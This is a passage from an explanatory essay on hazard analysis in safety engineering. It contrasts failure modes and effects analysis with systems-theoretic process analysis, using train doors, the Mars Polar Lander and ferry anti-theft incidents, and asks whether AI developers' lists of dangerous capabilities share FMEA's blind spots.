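# Component failure enumeration and systems-theoretic hazard analysis as models for AI risk lists

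## Hazard analysis and the question it raises for AI risk lists

In hazard analysis, a part of safety engineering, engineers work out how a system such as an aircraft or a chemical plant could cause harm, and use what they learn to change its design or operation before an accident happens. With one long-established method, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part of the system can fail. With a newer one, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start from the harm they want to prevent and work out how control over the whole system could be inadequate. A few researchers now apply such methods to artificial intelligence, where developers and regulators keep their own lists of risks.

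The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military programmes, ranks the remedies for the hazards an analysis finds. Designers should first look for a design in which the hazard does not arise. If they can't find one, they should change the design to make an accident rarer or less severe, then add safety devices, then warnings, and rely on signs, training and protective gear last. A programme may not record a hazard as eliminated because of training or warnings, however thorough. Engineers want the analysis early partly because the best remedies are available only while the design can still change.

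### The basic terms

Suppose a car runs into the back of a lorry and the driver is hurt. The injury is a *loss*. In their handbook on STPA, Leveson and Thomas (2018) use the word for any outcome that is unacceptable to the stakeholders, including deaths, wrecked cars, pollution, an abandoned mission or a leak of sensitive information.

A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. For the car, it is the state of being closer to the vehicle in front than its speed allows. This usually causes no harm, but it can lead to a crash if a lorry ahead brakes hard on a wet road. Leveson and Thomas distinguish hazards from losses because designers can do something about hazards but cannot control all the conditions that turn them into losses. Whether a release from a nuclear plant kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on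 where people live. The engineers cannot change the wind and probably cannot change where people live, but they can do something about the release. Similarly, a car's designers cannot stop the lorry ahead from braking.

Leveson and Thomas also require a hazard to be a state that the system should never enter. An aircraft in flight can crash, but "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard because aircraft are meant to fly.

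A *component* is a part of the system, at whatever level of detail suits the analyst, such as a brake pad or the entire braking system. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, points out that the analyst has to choose both this level and the outer edge of the system. A study of a car alone will leave out the driver's habits, and one that includes the driver may still leave out other vehicles, such as a lorry.

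*Failure* has a narrower meaning in engineering than in ordinary speech. A component fails when it does not or cannot perform its intended function, as defined by its requirements. A brake line that leaks has failed. Nancy Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, describes a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. *Reliability* is the probability that a component or system will meet its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions, so the brakes were also reliable.

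They did not make the car safe, though. Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents, where an accident is an event that brings an unplanned and unacceptable loss. A system can also be unreliable but safe. Leveson and Thomas give the example of air brakes, in which air pressure holds the brakes off. If the line breaks, the pressure drops and the brakes come on. A vehicle with a poor brake line might often be stranded without hurting anyone. One can assess a brake line's reliability on its own, but assessing its safety requires knowing about the vehicle, the driver and the road.

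Definitions of safety and accidents vary slightly across the field. The Department of Defense defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause harm, which is stricter than an absence of accidents. By this definition, a driver who tailgates for years without crashing has still not been safe. The department's term for an accident, "mishap", covers unintentional harm, plus environmental damage from planned events. Leveson and Thomas don't limit losses to unintentional harm. This difference matters more for AI than for cars, because one of the main worries about AI is that somebody will use a model to do harm on purpose.

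### Bottom-up and top-down analysis

Bottom-up analysis runs from parts to effects. The analyst supposes that something has gone wrong with one part, traces the consequences, and then moves to the next part. For example, if the brake line leaks, the pressure falls and the car takes longer to stop. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) calls this inductive reasoning and sums it up as the question "What happens if…?" The starting point can also be a burst pipe, or even the removal of one item from a school district's budget. The method is broad, so an analyst who goes through everything may find a harmful outcome that nobody had anticipated. But faults can combine, and a machine with 100 failure modes (particular ways in which a component can fail) has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three to examine in addition to the 100 single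 cases. FMEA, the bottom-up method that matters most for the comparison with AI, examines failure modes one at a time.

Top-down analysis runs from losses, or from the events that lead to them, back to causes. The analyst starts with "the car does not stop in time" and asks what could bring that about. The brakes may have given too little force, the driver may have pressed the pedal late, or the gap may have been too short, and each of these has causes of its own. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend working back in very small steps. If no water comes out of a tap, the analyst should first consider whether the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it, and in the second case should check the pipe before considering the water company. The usual product is a fault tree, a diagram with the unwanted event at the top and the combinations of causes branching out below. A few trees can cover a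 complex system. For the Minuteman missile, analysts drew just three, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a "fault launch", and Stamatelatos and colleagues judge that these gave a complete overview of the system. But a tree includes only those causes of its top event that the analyst considers realistic, and analysts draw trees only for outcomes they have thought of.

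FMEA works bottom-up and STPA works top-down, but they also differ in what they treat as a cause. A fault tree runs top-down, as STPA does, yet an analyst can build one entirely from component failures. Leveson considers such a tree inadequate for safety and FMEA the wrong tool for safety altogether.

Fault trees can be broader than that. Stamatelatos and colleagues include human and software errors in them, and use the wider word "fault" for cases that are not failures. Their example is a drawbridge that opens at the wrong moment because the attendant told it to. The bridge worked as commanded, so it has not failed, but its opening still belongs in the tree. They also disagree with Leveson about direction. They think analysts generally need both top-down work, to keep attention on the event that matters, and bottom-up work, to make sure the analysis is broad enough. So it is still disputed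 whether engineers should replace bottom-up methods or supplement them. If STPA finds accidents that FMEA misses, that alone does not show whether the direction of the analysis or the wider idea of a cause is responsible.

### What an analysis leaves out

Analysts miss things whichever method they use. Vesely and colleagues say it is impossible to identify every hazard or every component failure mode in a system of any complexity. They also show with a small calculation how an omission can mislead.

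Say the analysts consider events with a probability of around 10⁻³, or one in a thousand, and draw the boundary of the system so that some other events, with a probability of around 10⁻⁴, fall outside it. The designers then duplicate the vulnerable parts. Now two independent faults have to coincide before anything goes wrong, and the probability of that is about

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.

The system's calculated probability of failure is one in a million, but events outside the boundary still have a probability of 10⁻⁴ and now account for nearly all of the risk. The system is therefore about a hundred times more likely to fail than its analysts believe. Similarly, when people use any list to direct their precautions, the better they protect against the hazards on it, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from hazards it omits.

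A partial analysis can still be useful. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that a ship can be given lifeboats without predicting everything that might sink it. A thorough analysis of hazards can prevent whole classes of accident even when some causes remain unknown.

Critics of FMEA argue that a list of failures, however long, leaves out a whole kind of accident, in which every component meets its requirements and the harm comes from the way the components interact. Adding more failures to the list would not help. This objection is much stronger than saying that a list is incomplete, which is true of every list.

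### Lists of dangerous capabilities

AI developers and regulators also work largely from lists. A company's safety framework, which sets out how it will handle severe risks, typically names a few dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The company tests its models for each one and ties safeguards to the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish such frameworks, and governments have begun to build on them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) cites California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework, and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, under which developers evaluate and mitigate "systemic risks". The paper describes the dominant approach to these models as "model-focused assurance", in which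 the evidence for safety comes mainly from examining the model and much less from examining the people, software and organisation around it.

A *general-purpose model* is an AI model that can do many kinds of task, including some that nobody built or tested it for. The same model can translate a letter, write software and explain a chemistry paper. Brakes have one job, so an engineer can write down what doing it properly means, but nobody can list all the jobs of a general-purpose model in advance because its users keep finding new ones.

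The central question is whether listing dangerous capabilities misses risks that arise because a system can do almost anything, just as listing component failures missed accidents that arose from interactions between components.

That is two questions, and they could have different answers. The first is whether the analogy holds. Lists of failure modes and lists of dangerous capabilities are alike in that people draw up a finite set of items beforehand and then check them one by one. But a component fails when it does not do something, whereas a model often has a dangerous capability precisely because it works well. Failure also presupposes a requirement, since, as Leveson notes, no behaviour counts as a failure where nobody has specified or assumed one. Capability lists may share the weakness that critics find in FMEA, they may have a different weakness that resembles it, or the two kinds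 of list may be only superficially alike.

Even if capability lists overlook a whole kind of risk, STPA would not necessarily find it. Any systems method requires the analyst to define the system. Vesely and colleagues call it futile to analyse something that one cannot clearly identify, and they require a system to have a purpose. Their cautionary example is Dante's Inferno, which is divided into levels but which an engineer could not analyse as he might analyse the plumbing in his house. An AI model is easier to identify, but the analyst must still decide whether the system under study is the model, the company that runs it, or the society that uses it. Carlucci and colleagues set the system boundary around the developer's organisation and treated society as a stakeholder outside it. They acknowledge that other analysts, working from the same sources, would plausibly arrive at a different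 set of hazards.

Conversely, STPA might be useful for AI even if the comparison between capability lists and FMEA does not hold, since a method can find real hazards whether or not the existing lists have failed in the way its advocates suppose.

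## Failure modes and effects analysis

FMEA started as a way to make weapons more reliable. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) dates the first procedure to 1949 and a similar one, from the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, to 1955. Aerospace engineers refined the method in the 1960s, when NASA used it on Apollo and other programmes. By the 1970s it had spread to civil aviation, car making and offshore oil exploration.

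Aircraft engineers now tend to combine FMEA with fault trees. In the car industry, Chrysler, Ford and General Motors published a joint manual in 1993. Its fourth edition was *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2008), from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a US industry body. In 2019 AIAG merged its guidance with that of VDA, the German car industry's association, and AIAG (2019) described FMEA as the industry's most commonly used risk analysis method. *Enhanced Approach for Prioritisation of Failures in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Al-dalain, Beithou and colleagues, 2024) lists healthcare among its other uses. A hospital can treat each step of a procedure, such as checking a dose, as the "part" that might fail. Many of the people who tried this in UK hospitals, under the Safer Patients Initiative, had doubts about the method's reliability or validity.

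### The worksheet

An FMEA produces a table, or worksheet, with a row for each failure mode. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) gives full instructions for filling it in. The department cancelled this standard in 1998, but engineers still use it widely.

Before filling in the rows, analysts describe what the system does in each phase of its work, diagram how its parts depend on one another, and define what counts as a failure. They also choose whether to list physical parts, usually from the smallest up (the hardware approach), or the outputs that each item should produce, usually from the whole system down (the functional approach). FMEA is mostly bottom-up, but the department let analysts start from either end.

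Take an automatic train door controller, which Thomas uses as an example for STPA. The controller commands a motor to open and close the doors. Suppose it relies on a motion sensor and a doorway sensor, which shines a light beam across the opening. These parts and their failures are illustrative. The analysts might fill in a row for the doorway sensor like this:

The first columns list the *item*, with a reference number, and its *function*, which is to signal to the controller whether anything is blocking the doorway. The rest of the row depends on how the analysts word the function, because they count only departures from it as failures.

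The analyst next records the *failure mode*, which here is that the sensor reports a clear doorway when somebody is standing in it. To make omissions less likely, the department has analysts compare each item with a list of typical conditions. The item may operate too early, fail to operate when it should, operate intermittently, fail to stop when it should, lose its output, or give a degraded output. The last entry covers any conditions specific to the system. If the sensor can also report a blockage in a clear doorway, that is a separate failure mode and needs its own row.

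The analysts might write "short circuit in the receiver" under *cause*. A failure mode can have several causes, and the analysts should record all the probable ones.

The *local effect* is that the controller receives a false "clear" signal. One level up, the controller commands the doors to close. The *system effect* is that the doors close on a passenger.

*Detection* is how an operator would find out about the failure, for example from a warning light. If the operator has no way of finding out, the analysts also have to work out what would happen if a second failure occurred while the first was still hidden.

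The last column is for *action*, such as adding a circuit that tests the beam before every closing. The department's own form has a "remarks" column for this and a separate one for existing safeguards, including backup parts and anything the operator could do to limit the damage.

Analysts also give each failure mode a severity. The department's scale runs from Category I, for failures that may cause death or the loss of an entire weapon system, to Category IV, for those that lead only to unscheduled maintenance or repair. If they have data on how often parts fail, they can add a criticality analysis, and the method is then called FMECA. For each failure mode they calculate

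C = β × α × λ × t

where λ is the part's failure rate, t is the operating time, α is the fraction of the part's failures that take this form, and β is the probability that such a failure leads to the loss in question. Suppose the doorway sensor fails twice in a million hours, 30% of its failures are false "clear" signals, and one in ten of those injures somebody. Over 5,000 hours,

C = 0.1 × 0.3 × (2 × 10⁻⁶) × 5,000 = 0.0003,

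or three injuries for every 10,000 doors that run for that long. The value of β is the analyst's own judgement, but the other numbers can come from records.

### The risk priority number

Car makers traditionally ranked the rows in a simpler way, with the risk priority number:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The team usually scores each factor from 1 to 10, so the RPN lies between 1 and 1,000. A severity of 10 means the worst effects, and an occurrence of 10 means the most frequent failures. A detection score of 10 means that later tests are *least* likely to catch the problem. The four rows below, for the train doors, are shortened and use illustrative scores.

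| Item | Failure mode | System effect | S | O | D | RPN | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway sensor | Reports a clear doorway when it is blocked | Doors close on a passenger | 8 | 4 | 5 | 160 | Test the beam before each closing |
| Motion sensor | Reports that the train has stopped when it is moving | Doors can open between stations and a passenger may fall out | 10 | 4 | 3 | 120 | Add a second motion sensor |
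| Door motor | Runs slowly because of wear | Passengers wait a few seconds longer | 3 | 8 | 5 | 120 | Replace gears on a schedule |
| Door motor | Seizes with the doors closed | Passengers cannot get out in an emergency | 9 | 4 | 3 | 108 | Fit a manual release |

The faulty motion sensor could kill a passenger and the slow motor is a nuisance, but both have an RPN of 120. The seized motor, which could trap people in a fire, ranks last.

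Ties like this are common. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products, and 24 of the combinations have a product of 120. AIAG and VDA (2019) made the same complaint about combinations with an RPN of 80.

A finer scale would not solve the problem, because the scores are ordinal, meaning they show order but not distance. On one traditional occurrence scale, a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 scores 4 and a rate of 1 in 8 scores 8, so the score doubles while the rate increases 250-fold. Between scores of 9 and 10, the rate rises only from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2. An article in Quality Digest points out that even adding scores makes no sense unless the steps between them are equal, and multiplying them requires more than that.

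If the top grade on the severity scale were labelled 20 instead of 10, the grades would be in the same order and the train would be just as dangerous, but the motion sensor's RPN would rise to 240 and it would move to the top of the table. A ranking that depends on arbitrary labels gives the team little information about risk. The criticality number C avoids this problem because it multiplies actual rates and probabilities, though its accuracy depends on how well those are estimated.

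*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005) grants that the RPN is easy to apply but calls it "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". A team that used the RPN only as a rough first sort, and reviewed every severe failure mode regardless of its score, would probably avoid serious mistakes. The danger is greater if managers set a cut-off and ignore whatever falls below it.

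AIAG and VDA's 2019 handbook replaces the RPN with an *action priority*. A single table assigns a high, medium or low priority to each of the 1,000 combinations of scores, giving most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. If the priority is high, the team must either find an improvement or document why the existing controls are adequate. If it is medium, the team should do so, and if it is low, the team may. AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* lists General Motors, Ford, BMW and Volkswagen among the companies that accept the handbook. SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, added the method to its own FMEA standard.

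The new table avoids the bad arithmetic, but it still relies on the judgement of the people who filled it in and of the team that scores each row. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), from the German association's quality centre (VDA QMC), says that suppliers to both European and North American car makers used to have to evaluate their FMEAs on two different sets of tables. Action priorities change only the order in which engineers deal with the rows, so they don't help with a failure mode that nobody has written down.

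### Fault trees and HAZOP

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1961 for the Minuteman missile. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) gives an example with two pumps, either of which can supply enough water. Each pump can fail in four ways, and the supply is cut off only if both fail, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of events that cut off the supply. Fault trees run top-down, but their branches usually still end in component failures.

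In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team uses prompts like "more", "less" and "reverse" to consider how a process, such as the flow of a chemical through a plant, could deviate from what the designers intended. A deviation need not involve a failure, so HAZOP has a somewhat wider scope than FMEA. Leveson and Thomas still group it with fault trees, because both treat an accident as a chain of events.

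### Why analysts can study parts separately

Engineers often calculate a machine's reliability from the reliability of its parts. If a machine needs all five of its parts, and each works with a probability of 0.99, they multiply these probabilities to get 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, for the whole machine. Leveson and Thomas set out four assumptions behind this method.

The first assumption is that each part operates independently. A second motion sensor on the train helps much less if both sensors share a power supply. Thomas cites the shuttle Challenger, where engineers originally treated a second O-ring as an independent backup, although low temperature could affect both rings.

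Parts must also behave the same way alone as they do in the whole system. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator in Graz with the same rudder pedals as the certified aircraft. The pedals often break in the simulator but not in the aircraft. When a real aircraft comes to a stop, its nose dips slightly, and pilots who feel the dip ease off the brakes. The simulator's software leaves out the dip, so pilots press harder and for longer. An engineer who tested only the pedals would conclude that they needed to be stronger, but the better remedy is to change the software.

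Third, parts and events must not interact through feedback loops or in other indirect ways. If passengers learn that the train doors reopen whenever something blocks them, more people may jump in at the last moment. The doorway sensor is then exposed to far more blockages than its designers expected, partly because it works well.

Finally, analysts must be able to examine interactions two at a time and combine the results. Opening the doors away from a platform is dangerous on an ordinary journey, but it may be right if the train has stopped because of a fire. An analyst who considered only the doors and the train's position would miss this.

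Leveson and Thomas accept that the assumptions were true, or close enough, for older electromechanical systems, and that they still hold for some properties of modern ones. They don't think safety is one of them once a system depends heavily on software. One of their examples, taken from Bartley and Lingberg of the US Federal Aviation Administration, is a "flaps extended" signal that an aircraft's flap controller sends to other systems. The signal could mean only that the pilot has moved the lever, that the flaps have left the "up" position, which happens almost immediately, or that they have reached the first extended position, which may take another five to ten seconds. If engineers change the controller from one meaning to another, the document that defines the interface can stay the same, but a system that relies on the signal may start to misbehave. The receiving system's designers are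 best placed to notice the problem, but they may not have heard about the change.

### What the method covers

Analysts who complete a thorough FMEA can claim to have covered every failure mode of every listed part, relative to a specified function, which is valuable. The Department of Defense also required analysts to list any items they left out and explain why, so a reader could see what the analysis did not cover.

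Failure modes and effects analysis mostly considers failures one at a time, though the department made some exceptions. Analysts must follow up undetectable failures, and when they examine a backup or safety device, they must assume that the failure that makes it necessary has occurred. They are also supposed to identify other multiple failures that could be catastrophic or critical, but the worksheet includes no systematic way to find them.

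For physical parts with clear jobs and a known history of failure, FMEA is often sufficient. For example, nobody disputes what the door motor is for, engineers know how motors wear out, and once they see that a single seized motor could trap passengers, they can add a manual release. The method also suits work where reliability is the goal, such as planning maintenance. Analysts have to apply it early, though. The department thought the greatest criticism of FMECA was that it had done little to improve designs, chiefly because analysts worked too late or in isolation from the designers.

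Thomas, who also co-wrote the STPA handbook, thinks analysts who use the method for safety spend effort in the wrong places. They examine the slow motor in as much detail as the faulty motion sensor, even though the slow motor endangers nobody. He is more concerned about dangers that do not start with a failure. Software is the main example, since it does not wear out and keeps doing what its programmers told it to do, even when that is unsafe. The department stated that its standard did not apply to software. Engineers have since adapted FMEA to software by working from lists of common defects. This helps with familiar mistakes, but someone still has to recognise that the specified behaviour is wrong.

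The same difficulty can arise with a part as simple as the doorway sensor. Suppose the designers place the beam at waist height and require the sensor to report any interruption. A toddler walks underneath, the sensor correctly reports no interruption, and the doors close. The sensor has met its specification, so this does not count as a failure mode. It would count if the analysts had written the function as "detect anyone in the doorway", but they would still have to think of the case where someone passes under the beam.

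## Accidents in which no component fails

The toddler under the light beam is an invented example, but NASA probably lost a spacecraft in much the same way. The spacecraft's software met the specification its programmers were given, but that specification left out something important.

### The Mars Polar Lander

On 3 December 1999 the Mars Polar Lander turned to enter the Martian atmosphere, and nobody heard from it again. It could not send data during the descent because the project had funded only what directly helped it to land. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, set up a review board. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the descent engines probably shut down too early. The board had little doubt about this cause, though it could not rule out others.

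The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of landing or the lander might tip over, so the software reacted to the first leg that reported contact with the ground. JPL reconstructed what probably happened:

1. About 1,500 metres up, while the lander still hung from its parachute, its three legs swung out. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The jolt made the sensors give a brief false signal, which typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds in tests.
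2. The software was already reading each sensor 100 times a second, and it treated two "touchdown" readings in a row as a landing. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produces two such readings, and one of under 10 milliseconds never does. In between, it depends on the timing. At least one leg gave two readings, and the software stored a landing for that leg.
3. The false signal died away and the sensor went back to reading correctly, but the stored value stayed.
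4. About a minute later the radar detected that the lander was 40 metres up, which allowed the software to act on a landing. The software first checked whether any sensor was stuck on. None was, so it marked them all as healthy.
5. With a stored landing, a healthy sensor and permission to act, the software shut down the engines. The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second and hit the ground at 20 or more.

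One extra line of code to clear the stored value would have prevented this. An engineer exposed the flaw while testing the next lander, planned for 2001. He pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised when the engines still cut out before landing. Engineers then deployed the new lander's legs twice in a chamber that simulated Martian temperatures. Both times, at least one leg gave a false signal that would have stopped the engines.

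No component failed to meet its own specification. The engines stopped on command. The sensors gave the signals that such sensors usually give when the legs deploy, which engineers had seen in a test in June 1997. The software also met its specification, but it violated a requirement for the whole system that it must not use the sensor data until the lander had descended to 12 metres, a figure that engineers later changed to 40. Engineers had left that requirement out when they wrote the software specification.

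Leveson's *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation* presents the loss as an accident with no component failures, which is right if the software is judged against its specification. The software engineers started reading the sensors early to even out the load on the processor. Leveson says they decided this themselves, but it was a system requirement, because sudden changes in load had caused problems on other missions. This correction helps her argument, because the programmers were following instructions on this point too.

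### Cars stuck on ferries

Leveson and Thomas's other example involves car ferries in Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled the rental cars, which then could not drive off at the other end. In the handbook's version, this brought the ferry system to a standstill.

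The real incident was apparently smaller. In 2017 GeekWire, a Seattle news site, reported that three cars from BMW's ReachNow car-sharing service had got stuck over a holiday weekend. Crews had to tow two of them off, and the third eventually drove off. According to GeekWire's first story, one customer spent four hours on a ferry because his wheels had locked.

According to the company, no component failed here either. The device reacted as designed to a car moving with its engine off, and the ferry crossed the water. This is a clearer example than the lander because nobody seems to have dropped a requirement. However, ReachNow had promoted ferry trips on Twitter the previous autumn, so they were not an unusual use of the cars.

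More than three years later it happened again with another company's car. The anti-theft device in a Toyota from the GIG car-sharing service came on if someone left the car unlocked with the ignition off. The ferry system had asked drivers to stay in their cars during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the driver switched off the engine and stayed inside with the doors unlocked. GeekWire reported that he made the crossing three times before he got off, and that his car kept 15 or 20 others from boarding. In 2017 ReachNow had advised customers to leave a door unlocked during the crossing, which would have helped to set off the device in a GIG car.

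### Reliability and safety

A component can be reliable or unreliable, and the system around it can be safe or unsafe. All four combinations occur:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | A lock that stops pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, on a dry runway | The same lock on a flooded runway |
| **Unreliable** | A worn train door motor that makes passengers wait | An aircraft battery that overheats far more often than its maker calculated |

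Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing but is dangerous in flight, so software blocks it until signs such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed indicate that the aircraft has landed. Leveson and Thomas describe a landing on a runway so wet that the wheels slid over the water. The software, working as designed, therefore kept reverse thrust locked, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

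In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev touched down so softly in a crosswind that its weight switches did not register the landing, so reverse thrust stayed locked. The pilots expected it to engage as it always had and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment. A stricter lock would better prevent reverse thrust in the air, but it would make accidents like this one more likely.

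The battery was unreliable. Its maker had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The malfunction also cut power to the valves that should have directed smoke out of the aircraft, so this safeguard stopped working when the crew needed it. Many accidents probably combine a component failure with an interaction like this one.

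Leveson's slides associate FMEA with scenarios that are unreliable but not unsafe, and STPA with those that are unsafe but not unreliable. This is a little unfair to FMEA, which also finds dangerous failures such as the seized door motor that traps passengers. Her point that FMEA tends to miss scenarios that are unsafe but not unreliable is better supported. Fowler and Pierce, in *Safety Engineering*, also argue that common practice, encouraged by the standards in some industries, treats safety too narrowly as a matter of reliability.

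It is less clear how many accidents fall into that region. Leveson told MIT News that very reliable components have only a minor effect on accidents in complex systems. She is more cautious in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), where she accepts that many losses still come from component failures but argues that interactions among parts that all work as designed are becoming more important. She also states that most software-related losses come from mistakes in the requirements, but she cites her own 2012 book and a 1992 study for this, so a more recent count would be useful.

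### What engineers mean by "emergent"

Engineers call a property *emergent* if it arises from the way a system's parts interact and cannot be found by examining each part alone. Weight is not emergent, because a system's weight is the sum of its parts' weights. Leveson and Thomas count safety, security and ease of maintenance as emergent. An engineer who studied only the lander's leg sensor, or only its software, would not have learned that together they would stop the engines 40 metres up.

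This can be explained by the parts and how they interact. Once the review board had the software's logic and the sensor's signals, it could work out to within a few milliseconds which signals would stop the engines. Some philosophers use *strong emergence* to mean a property that nobody could deduce even from complete knowledge of the parts and their interactions. Consciousness is the usual candidate. If safety were emergent in that sense, analysing a design for hazards would have little point.

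AI researchers use *emergent* in yet another sense, for abilities that small models lack and larger models of the same kind have, such as some kinds of arithmetic. They disagree about whether these abilities really appear suddenly or only seem to because of how the tests are scored. This sense involves comparing models of different sizes, whereas the engineers' sense concerns parts inside one system. A group of AI agents could create a hazard that is emergent in the engineers' sense without any agent gaining a new ability. The criticism of FMEA depends only on the engineers' sense.

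### Perrow's normal accidents

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that interactions within certain technologies are bound to cause what he called system accidents, or *normal accidents*. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues summarise and criticise his theory in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009).

Perrow's theory depends on two features. A system has *interactive complexity* if its parts affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot follow at the time. It has *tight coupling* if one event leads to the next with too little delay or slack for anyone to step in. When a system has both, a small local failure can spread before anyone understands it. Perrow argues that backup parts don't solve the problem, because they make the system more complex and can encourage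 people to take risks. Leveson and colleagues agree about backups. For instance, trust in Challenger's second O-ring encouraged managers to launch in cold weather.

Perrow's accidents still begin with something going wrong in one place, though it may be minor, while Leveson's can happen without any failure. The bigger disagreement is about whether accidents can be prevented. Perrow placed whole industries on a chart of complexity and coupling, and thought accidents were inevitable in those that were both highly complex and tightly coupled. Leveson and colleagues reply that engineers choose how complex and how tightly coupled a design will be. Their best example is air traffic control, whose designers divided the sky into sectors, limited how the sectors interact, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

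They also argue that the chart predicts accidents poorly. Nuclear weapons and aircraft are in the worst corner, yet no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident and airliners rarely crash. Manufacturing is in a safer position, but it includes oil refineries and chemical plants, many of which have high accident rates. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some industries' positions from their accident rates, which would make the theory circular.

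This is a good reason to distrust the chart, but it does not refute the claim that some accidents are inevitable, because an inevitable event can be rare. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that the many near misses with nuclear weapons collected by the political scientist Scott Sagan could be evidence of either good design or good luck. They also accept Perrow's basic point that engineers cannot foresee every interaction in a very complex system.

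Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design* (2020), an admiring blog post, takes Leveson to mean that accidents always result from design error. Her own list of causes also includes poor maintenance, weak management and pressure to produce. But she does think design can prevent the kind of accident Perrow considered normal.

Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that the simple, loosely coupled designs that help prevent such accidents are often less efficient and may not do the job at all. The Mars Polar Lander had about half the budget of the previous Mars lander. Much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, some worked 80, and many key technical areas had only one person. The review board thought these conditions had led to a breakdown in communication between groups. Better design could have prevented the loss, but it would probably have required a bigger budget or a less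 ambitious mission.

### Are these failures after all?

The claim that nothing failed can seem like a quibble over words, since a rule left out of a specification can naturally be called a failure of the requirements or the design. JPL lists the early engine shutdown among the lander's potential "failure modes" and refers to a software error. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) attributes the loss to missing code, inadequate testing and poorly integrated communications systems.

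Using the word that way would not have helped anyone find the problem before the landing. Suppose an analyst had filled in an FMEA row for the touchdown software. The function, taken from the software specification, would be to report a landing after two consecutive "touchdown" readings from a healthy sensor. The failure modes would be departures from this, such as reporting a landing after only one reading or relying on a sensor that the software had marked as bad. The software instead reported a landing from two readings that were a minute old, which the specification did not rule out. To list this as a failure mode, the analyst would already have had to know that the specification was wrong.

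A defender of FMEA can reply that the analyst chose the wrong function. If the function is "stop the engines on landing and not before", then the failure mode is operating too early, which is the first entry in the Department of Defense's list of typical conditions. The list also includes intermittent operation, which would prompt the analyst to ask what a brief false signal from a leg sensor might do. That question would have been useful. According to JPL's account, engineers had tested the software with a sensor stuck on and gained some confidence when it correctly ignored that sensor, but they never tested an intermittent signal.

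This is a good reply, although the department never meant its procedure for software. It suggests that the weakness lies more in where analysts get their list of functions than in the worksheet. But an analyst who asked the right question could still have got the wrong answer. The system requirements ruled out using the sensors above 40 metres, and the false signal would have ended before the lander descended to that height, so the analyst might well have written "no effect". JPL suspects that a systems engineer who heard about the false signals might have reasoned the same way.

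A fault tree, an older method of analysis, identified the danger to the Mars Polar Lander before the landing. After NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, more than 50 senior JPL experts reviewed the Polar Lander's descent, and their fault tree included a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, described the software's design and testing to them. The description left them with no concerns, but they lacked an accurate account of how the software behaved. The lander is therefore poor evidence that only a systems method could have identified the danger.

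An ordinary test might have revealed the problem. In June 1998 engineers deployed the legs with the touchdown software running, but a mistake in a wiring drawing kept the sensors' signals from reaching it. After correcting the wiring, technicians pushed on the footpads and confirmed that the sensors worked, but they did not deploy the legs again.

The ferry example is harder for the defender to answer. As with the toddler in the train doorway, wording the function better, for example as "disable the car if someone is stealing it", would make this a failure mode, but the analyst would still have to think of ferries. A car company would also probably underrate the effect, recording that a customer cannot drive away and giving this a low severity. The effect is much worse on a crowded car deck, which the company neither designs nor runs. An analyst who studied the whole ferry service could start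 from vehicles being unable to leave the deck and ask what might cause that.

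## Systems-theoretic process analysis, step by step

STPA gives an analyst four steps for working back from an outcome, such as vehicles stranded on a ferry, to its possible causes. The analyst names the losses and hazards, models who or what controls the system, looks for commands that could lead to a hazard, and then works out how each command could come about. The method is based on a theory of why accidents happen, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes).

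### Safety as a matter of control

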